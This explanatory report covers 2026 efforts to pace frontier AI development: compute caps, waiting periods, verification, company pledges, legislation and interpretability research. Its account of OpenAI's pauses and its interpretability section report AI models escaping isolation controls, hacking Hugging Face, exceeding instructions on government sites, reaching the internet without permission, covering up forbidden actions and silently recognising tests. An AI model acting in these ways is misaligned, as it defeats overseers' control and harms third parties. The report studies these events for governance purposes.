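A cap set as a percentage also loosens as the company's compute grows. At that rate of growth, 15% of its compute in August 2028 would equal 66% of its compute in January 2027. Holding research compute constant would require lowering the cap to 6% after one year and 2.4% after two.

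A year is also about the longest the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead over China. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Larsen and Dean do not expect even a year to be enough.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a limit that applies only to AI researchers. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which still lets it use the new model for safety and security work.

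*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the rule to the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI might improve itself. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

A 60-day wait before using a new model would set a company's research back by less than 60 days, because the company can keep working with an old model that is only slightly worse. If the new model would make research 30% faster, 60 days of research with the old model achieve as much as 46 days with the new one, so the company loses about two weeks. The wait delays research more when each model is a big improvement on the last. It may therefore work best in a runaway loop, the situation Amodei fears most, and do little before then.

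Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait is far too short, comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He optimistically assumes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. One 14-day wait per generation would then add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait. Waits of 90 days would add about a year and a half, but only if companies also stopped using the old models for research during that time.

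The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but would start it only when a company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model, it certainly shouldn't let the model build its successor. Starting the wait at release would stop a company from secretly using one unreleased model to improve another. But it would also reward companies for releasing models sooner, and a rushed release might give criminals access to a dangerous model.

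A law that required a wait for each "significantly more capable" model would need to specify which earlier model to compare it with. Otherwise, a company could update its model every week, with each update too small to trigger a wait, and end the year with a model that is much better at research. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that had completed its wait.

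*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even this rule needs compute accounting. Auditors would have to confirm that none of the company's internal jobs used the restricted model and that no unlogged chips were running it. They would also have to look for research done through a customer account and passed back to the company. A company could even use a rival's newest model if the rival had already released it.

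### The other principles in Amodei's plan

The waiting period is one of five principles that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. Members of Congress have drafted bills with some of the same elements.

Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they started training it, when they started using it internally, and before they released it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models and could block releases and internal training. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors work inside large banks.

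None of these three measures slows development much on its own, since assessments and evaluators don't reduce a company's compute. But they let people outside the company know when to stop it, and testing also gives those people the power to do so.

Amodei considers two designs for the remaining principle, pacing the frontier. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes them as a limit on compute for research and development, and a block on training or deploying models whose safeguards haven't kept up. Amodei would accept either but prefers the block because it gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards. A company with better safeguards could go faster under the block but would gain nothing from them under a compute limit. Amodei suggests that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation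 and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

Lifland calls a rule of this kind conditional pacing, in contrast to a fixed limit that applies whatever the tests find. The incentive is an advantage, but the rule depends on how accurate the tests are. Anthropic gave up its earlier promise to pause partly because it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and a federal agency might have the same trouble. Regulators can enforce a compute limit without knowing how dangerous a model is. Lifland adds that conditional rules need compute accounting too, since a regulator who blocks a training run must be able to check that it isn't happening somewhere else.

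Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his passages on liability with approval. Liability could slow a careless company by making it expensive to rush. It does much less to prevent a catastrophe so large that no company would be left to pay damages or no court left to order them.

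### Why does a fixed compute threshold weaken?

The simplest limit to write into law is a ceiling on the compute used to train any one model, such as 10²⁶ operations. But developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after one year a developer who obeys the ceiling could build a model that would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ operations a year earlier. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to lower the ceiling to 10²⁶/6, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

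The gap between the two widens quickly. The table's last column shows how many H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, could reach the lowered ceiling in 100 days if each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Years since the ceiling | Original compute that 10²⁶ operations now match | Ceiling that holds capability constant | H100s needed to reach that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
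| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

If a regulator never changes the ceiling on training compute, improved algorithms will soon let developers train far more capable models without exceeding it. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep lowering the ceiling and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, which after three years could mean inspecting universities and medium-sized businesses.

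Algorithmic progress takes compute because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. They train many small models to compare methods, then larger ones to check whether the gains hold at scale. If they could run fewer experiments, efficiency would probably improve more slowly, and a fixed compute ceiling would remain effective for longer. For example, if a limit on experiments halved the pace of algorithmic progress, a sixfold improvement would take two years instead of one. Efficiency would then improve about 2.4-fold a year, and the regulator would have to lower the ceiling only to 4.1 × 10²⁵ after the first year.

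Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be. Some improvements show up in experiments that use little compute, and AI researchers might get better at predicting results without running experiments. But a limit on training runs alone still allows experiments, so unused methods build up into what Lifland calls a "software overhang". AI capabilities could then jump suddenly once training resumes, and China could steal the methods or they could spread to other developers. This is the main reason that Lifland, Larsen and Dean want to limit research compute as a whole.

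A threshold based on what models can do would avoid the problem, because it would apply however a developer had reached a given level. Parekh reports that Amodei credited OpenAI for a new metric of this kind, based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A single number is easy to compare across companies, but a regulator can't tell from how well a model predicts text whether it will hack its way out of a test.

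### Plan A and Plan S

Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown would be too short, because it expects to need many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. Larsen and Dean name two international plans that could be set up in the year they discuss.

*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, presents Plan A as a scenario in which the United States, China and other countries agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase is modelled on nuclear deterrence and presumably means that a country that cheated would expect to lose its data centres.

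Under an agreement that limits how far anyone may advance AI, publishing all AI research would make it much harder for one country to build up a secret lead, and it would let researchers everywhere look for dangers. It would also speed up the companies that are behind, and in a race without such limits it would help everybody. Plan A also spreads power among more companies, so if the agreement broke down, dozens of companies would be ready to race instead of a few.

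Plan S comes from MIRI, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a full version. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards superintelligence until that work could proceed safely. People would keep the AI applications that are already safe. The agreement would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Governments would track AI chips and check how their owners use them.

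The ban on research is the part most likely to alarm scientists, but a threshold could not last without something like it. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year until 2040, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁶ operations to fewer than an H100 performs in a minute to hold capability constant. The trend surely can't continue that long, but a plan that lasts for decades has to address algorithms as well as chips. MIRI would forbid the dangerous research, while the AI Futures Project would make it public so that nobody could exploit it alone.

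Lifland sees an immediate pause on AI research partly as a signal to China that the United States is serious about bargaining for Plan A or Plan S. If China proved determined to race regardless, the AI Futures Project would fall back on Plan B, in which the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China and try to slow China down. But Chinese officials who know about Plan B could see the bargaining as a way to gain time for it, and American officials could suspect the same of China.

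### Checking on a rival

American courts can enforce an audit of Anthropic, but no court can enforce an agreement between China and the United States. Each country would gain by cheating while the other obeyed the agreement, so each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

Chips are the most promising place to start. A United Nations (2025) brief on verification notes that compute is concentrated in a few companies and that inspectors can measure it, for example by counting operations per second or looking at how devices connect. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later compare the total with what they find in declared data centres. Smuggled chips and those bought before an agreement would be harder to account for. The brief adds that compute is contested because some countries already restrict chip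 exports. Those controls could complicate an agreement, since a Chinese company that obtained its chips illegally would have a strong reason not to declare them.

Large computing sites are hard to hide. The 29,000 H100s in the table would draw about 40 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, and satellites and electricity records could reveal a site of that size. A site with 130 H100s would be harder to detect this way because it would use less power than a large supermarket.

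Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to work out what it is being used for. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to communicate constantly, whereas customers' requests can run on small, separate groups of chips. Inspectors could therefore prevent large training runs by limiting the connections between groups. This limit would not stop experiments on small models or research done by AI agents. From outside the building, an agent that improves its company's next model looks much like one that writes software for a customer.

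Logs would help if inspectors could test them. Suppose a government falsifies 5% of the entries and inspectors re-run 60 random jobs to see whether the results match. The chance that they miss every false entry is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. To re-run the jobs, inspectors would need access to models and data that both countries keep secret, perhaps through equipment that neither side could use for spying. Re-running logged jobs also would not reveal chips left out of the log.

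Tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on satellites and inspectors, because an inspector can confirm that a data centre is off much more easily than that it is only answering customers' questions. But a shutdown would also take away AI services that more than a billion people use, so few governments would agree to one unless they were very frightened. David thinks better tools would make a treaty less disruptive and more likely, because they would let the data centres turn back on.

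Hidden compute matters more under a stricter agreement. While American companies spend most of their compute on capabilities research, a secret Chinese laboratory with 2% as much compute is no threat to their lead. If they cut that research to 15% of their compute, the laboratory becomes a more serious competitor. If they stop the research altogether, the laboratory becomes the largest AI research programme in the world. A long halt like Plan S would therefore need much better verification than a 60-day waiting period, from which a cheat could gain at most a few months.

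## What did the 2026 attempts to slow AI achieve?

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no leading company announced a pause. Musk launched xAI that July, and Google released Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, in December.

Most of the people who signed in 2023 had no say over what the leading companies did. In 2026 the heads of those companies called for a slower pace themselves, which makes the year a much better test of whether deliberate decisions can change the speed of AI development. A company can promise to slow down, a government can force it to, and its models can improve more slowly, but any of these can happen without the others. By early December 2026, companies had made many promises, but no American law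 limited how fast a company could improve its models, and no published measurement showed that progress had slowed.

### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies asked the US government, in a public statement, to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dario Amodei signed the statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety. Another 37 people signed it later. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed it, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

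The signers wanted the option to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to do so immediately. They wanted that option because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone down together. Anthropic had described the same collective action problem in February, when it dropped its promise to pause.

John Schulman, who worked at OpenAI and is now chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. It matters most to companies that would pause if they expected their rivals to pause too. Each has to guess what the others are thinking, and the statement made that a little easier. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate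 before the government got involved.

### OpenAI stops training twice

The Hugging Face incident also happened in July. OpenAI had lowered its usual safeguards to test how well its models could hack. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI describes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Condon (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI then halted the development of its models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources to safety.

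OpenAI had a second reason to be careful. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, disclosed early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had become the company's first model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

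OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that by 11 September so many people were using Astra that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Training and selling are separate decisions, so a company can pause one while speeding up the other.

The second halt came in late September. On the 25th, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites during the summer, and hours later it paused the training of its latest models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the pause instead to an internal model that got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional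 safeguards" and expected to pause again as new problems appeared.

These pauses are the clearest cases of a leading company stopping work on its own models because it found them frightening. OpenAI decided when to stop and when it was confident enough to start again. Outsiders can't easily tell how much either pause delayed the company.

### Nine hours on 12 September

On September 9, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI as wanting other companies to slow down with it. That week, Sam Altman told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire public warning about AI.

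Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives a timeline of Saturday 12 September. At 10 a.m. in Washington, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's recent appeals, quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis followed at 7 p.m., writing that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

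The four men had agreed to fairly little. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The first of his three steps, admitting embedded evaluators, was the only one a company could take alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, some of which would need government support to be legal. The third was for democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

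Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. Hassabis and Musk made no comparable promise in the posts Berkowitz quotes.

Amodei also thought the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expected it to be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He argued that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers.

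### Sacks and Trump object

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies that same night. He wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic meant it, they could start pacing themselves at once, without a law. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them for their own benefit, often to keep out smaller competitors. Sacks also raised the possibility of an "election-season psyop", since the midterm elections were 51 days away.

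Other critics warned that China would catch up. Amodei had already partly accepted this, writing that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

Trump had simpler objections. He thinks fears about AI are overblown, and two weeks later he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He believed that the people asking for a slowdown wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". His opposition mattered more than anything Sacks wrote, because two of Amodei's three steps depended on the US government.

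### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's AI company. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

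American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, but each may decide on its own to produce less, even if it expects the others to do the same. The legality of the 12 September posts therefore depends largely on whether the three men who wrote them were making an agreement or only giving their opinions of another man's essay.

If the companies did agree, their good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court rejected this defence.

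Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust*. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have some reason to be wary, because executives who meet to discuss slowing development could easily go on to discuss prices.

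Antitrust law obstructs less of Amodei's plan than one might think from the argument over the waiver. A company can admit evaluators or delay its own training without consulting anyone, and a speed limit that Congress imposes is not an agreement among competitors. The legal risk arises when companies agree on a speed among themselves. Companies could plausibly use that risk as an excuse for doing nothing, but it also gives them a good reason to want a law.

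To show that the alleged agreement harmed them, the subscribers will presumably have to argue that they got worse chatbots than they would have otherwise. That is hard to argue because three of the four companies released stronger models within about two months of the lawsuit.

### The White House accord and the hotline

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei and Musk signed for their companies, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that they accepted:

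1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, both in training and in use. They also cover hacking, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

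The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of making the measures law.

The accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development and no danger threshold at which a company must stop, and it provides for no government inspectors or penalties. A company could satisfy all four layers while training new models as fast as its chips allowed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

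The fourth layer could still do some good. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly would be harder to ignore. But the committee would be part of the company, and nobody outside could force it to act. Also on the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant.

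A few days earlier, Trump had agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate safety efforts. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If AI agents from one country attacked systems in the other, a quick explanation could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The hotline does not limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963 but did not agree on limits to their nuclear missiles until 1972.

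### Anthropic's November

Anthropic held its initial public offering on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in one. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and they cited its broken promise to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. Accelerationists also signed, though their complaints presumably differed from those of the safety researchers. By 24 November the organisers had counted over 1,000 signatures.

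On 30 November, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic was taking without any law or agreement. It had begun working with embedded evaluators, as he had promised in September. It was also adopting the 14-day version of his waiting period for AI that builds AI.

Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) from theft. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay and promised to extend it if the work was not good enough by January. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models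 to the general public until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches.

Amodei argued that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic now works. After recently reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At twice its old speed, a company that did nothing for six weeks would still make about 77% more progress in a year than it used to (46/52 × 2 ≈ 1.77). Anthropic can also keep running experiments and improving its existing models during the delay.

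The change in staffing may matter more than the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were now making the same move, including several of the most senior people in capabilities. Geoffrey Irving recommended this kind of reassignment. However, AI systems could do some of the work of the people who left capabilities.

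A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety measures improve and people themselves become more capable. They wrote that they would give up on superintelligence altogether if the only way to get it cost people their control over the future, but they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The two statements are compatible, because a limit set somewhere above human ability would not require OpenAI to slow down until models came near it.

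### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

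| Proposal | Main backer | What sets it apart | Direct limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards | None, beyond blocking dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model | None on training, though approval could delay a release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

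Only the SAFE AI Act would let a regulator set the pace of AI development, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. That is later than the period Amodei was worried about in September, when he feared that agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

None of the three proposals is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and members will then have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift after the midterms, and pressure for restrictions is growing. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further by forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal. But Trump told the companies to police themselves, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

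Governments have some binding rules for frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety frameworks. Since August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market, which would give companies a reason to be careful. Neither California's law nor the EU's limits how fast a company may train its next model.

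### What the companies released

The three leading companies released many new models in the months around the September endorsements.

| Company | Restraint it announced | Models it released |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training pauses in July and September | GPT-6 Astra (by 11 September), GPT-6.2 Astra (by mid-November) |
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, a 14-day wait and a six-week delay in pretraining | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
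| Google | The controls in the White House accord | Gemini 4 Carbon (28 October, to selected users), Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

Google's actions differed most from its words. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Neon was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. That period began on 30 September, after Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace. Constantin reports that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited Gemini's leap in performance to self-improvement, the first of the two dangers that had led Amodei to call for pacing.

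Chinese companies also kept releasing models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, although Berkowitz thought nobody in China was having second thoughts like those in America. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still far above the previous version's 33%.

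These releases are weaker evidence against the pledges than they look. Companies plan and train models months before releasing them, so much of the work on the autumn's models probably came before 12 September. The releases show that the companies mostly did not hold back finished models, but not whether they have since slowed their training. Anthropic's delay in pretraining will affect models that come out in 2027.

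To measure a slowdown, someone would have to track the same companies with the same tests before and after September, for long enough to see a difference. METR's figure for Anthropic comes closest, but it compares 2026 with the year before rather than autumn with summer, and it points to faster progress. Outsiders can't reliably use the compute in each new model instead. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent capability gains. A company could therefore train with less compute and still improve its models faster than before.

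METR could make its estimate only because Anthropic let it see internal data. If other companies allowed the same access and evaluators repeated the exercise every few months, they could tell whether a claimed slowdown was real. This ability to check may prove more useful than the delays themselves, since no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down without it.

### A real shift or a bid for favour?

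Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically points out that Altman could do something about his own worries. The criticism is fair, because the executives who called for a slowdown run the companies that would have to slow down. They also had much to gain from seeming responsible, because voters were turning against data centres and legislators had noticed that they could win support by cracking down. Berkowitz thinks that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

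Restraint also seemed to cost the companies little. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although share prices move for many reasons. Altman put off OpenAI's stock market debut, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. Within weeks OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

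However, a company that only wanted friendly regulation would probably have asked for a single weak federal law that overrides stricter state ones, which is what large companies usually want. Amodei's plan leaves states free to pass stricter laws and keeps companies liable for harm. His rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so they would do little to keep small start-ups out, though they could make it harder for one to catch up with the leaders. The July statement also fits the cynical reading poorly. A company can order its chief executive to say something popular, but more than a thousand employees at rival companies signed the statement in their own names.

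Anthropic and OpenAI have partly met Sacks's challenge. Both stopped or postponed training without waiting for a law. Amodei probably would not have predicted this in January, when he thought even slowing AI substantially was untenable. Google has announced nothing similar. The steps so far are small enough that a company could have taken them for publicity alone. It would be stronger evidence of commitment if a company kept waiting while a rival overtook it.

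The next evidence will come in January. If Anthropic starts pretraining then, the delay will have been about as short as it could be. Amodei has promised to wait longer if the company finds that its safeguards aren't ready. By then, though, OpenAI and Google may be further ahead, and shareholders who have owned Anthropic for less than two months will be watching its share price.

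## Could a research breakthrough change the course instead?

Companies and governments would have much less reason to slow AI development if researchers found a way to make very capable AI reliably safe. Companies could also change course without slowing down if somebody invented a safer kind of AI that worked as well as today's. Perfectly obedient AI would not turn against its makers, but a small group could still use it to seize power.

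To change the default trajectory, a breakthrough has to meet four conditions:

1. It works on systems more capable than those researchers tested it on.
2. People outside the company that uses it can check that it works.
3. It costs little in performance, so that a careful developer does not lose to a careless one.
4. Developers adopt it before dangerous systems arrive.

RLHF spread to every leading company because it was cheap and made products better, but it will probably fail on superhuman models. A method that was sound in theory but slow and expensive might help just as little, because companies would have less reason to adopt it.

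### Looking inside the network

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations, which later layers use to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. If they fully succeeded, they could detect a model that behaves well only because people are watching.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for partial answers had become urgent. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as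 Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Part of the urgency is that people monitor AI models mostly by reading what they write, including the reasoning they write out before answering. Lindsey worries that this will work less well as models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason for urgency is that Anthropic had real incidents to investigate, in which AI systems had attacked outside computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

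Translating activations into ordinary text has gone better than explaining the whole network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry much of the original's information. When the researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model had recognised that it was in a test but hadn't mentioned it.

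This training does not directly reward a description for being true, so the two copies could in principle settle on a private code in which a harmless sentence stands for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. They also released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can test the technique, though not on Claude. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

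Outsiders also need a way to tell true explanations from merely plausible ones. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found activity in its brain that seemed to track the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular interpretability methods have the same fault, because they can produce convincing explanations of networks with random values, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against rival explanations. Without such tests, a company could honestly report that it had found no deception in a model that was in fact deceptive.

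Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire still thinks it may be possible to explain neural networks fully. Early researchers found neurons with apparently unrelated functions, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they have too few neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes these findings mostly to flaws in one old model's design and to weak tools. In a preliminary audit of a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron's signal) have one main function, and that only 2–4% make no sense yet. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

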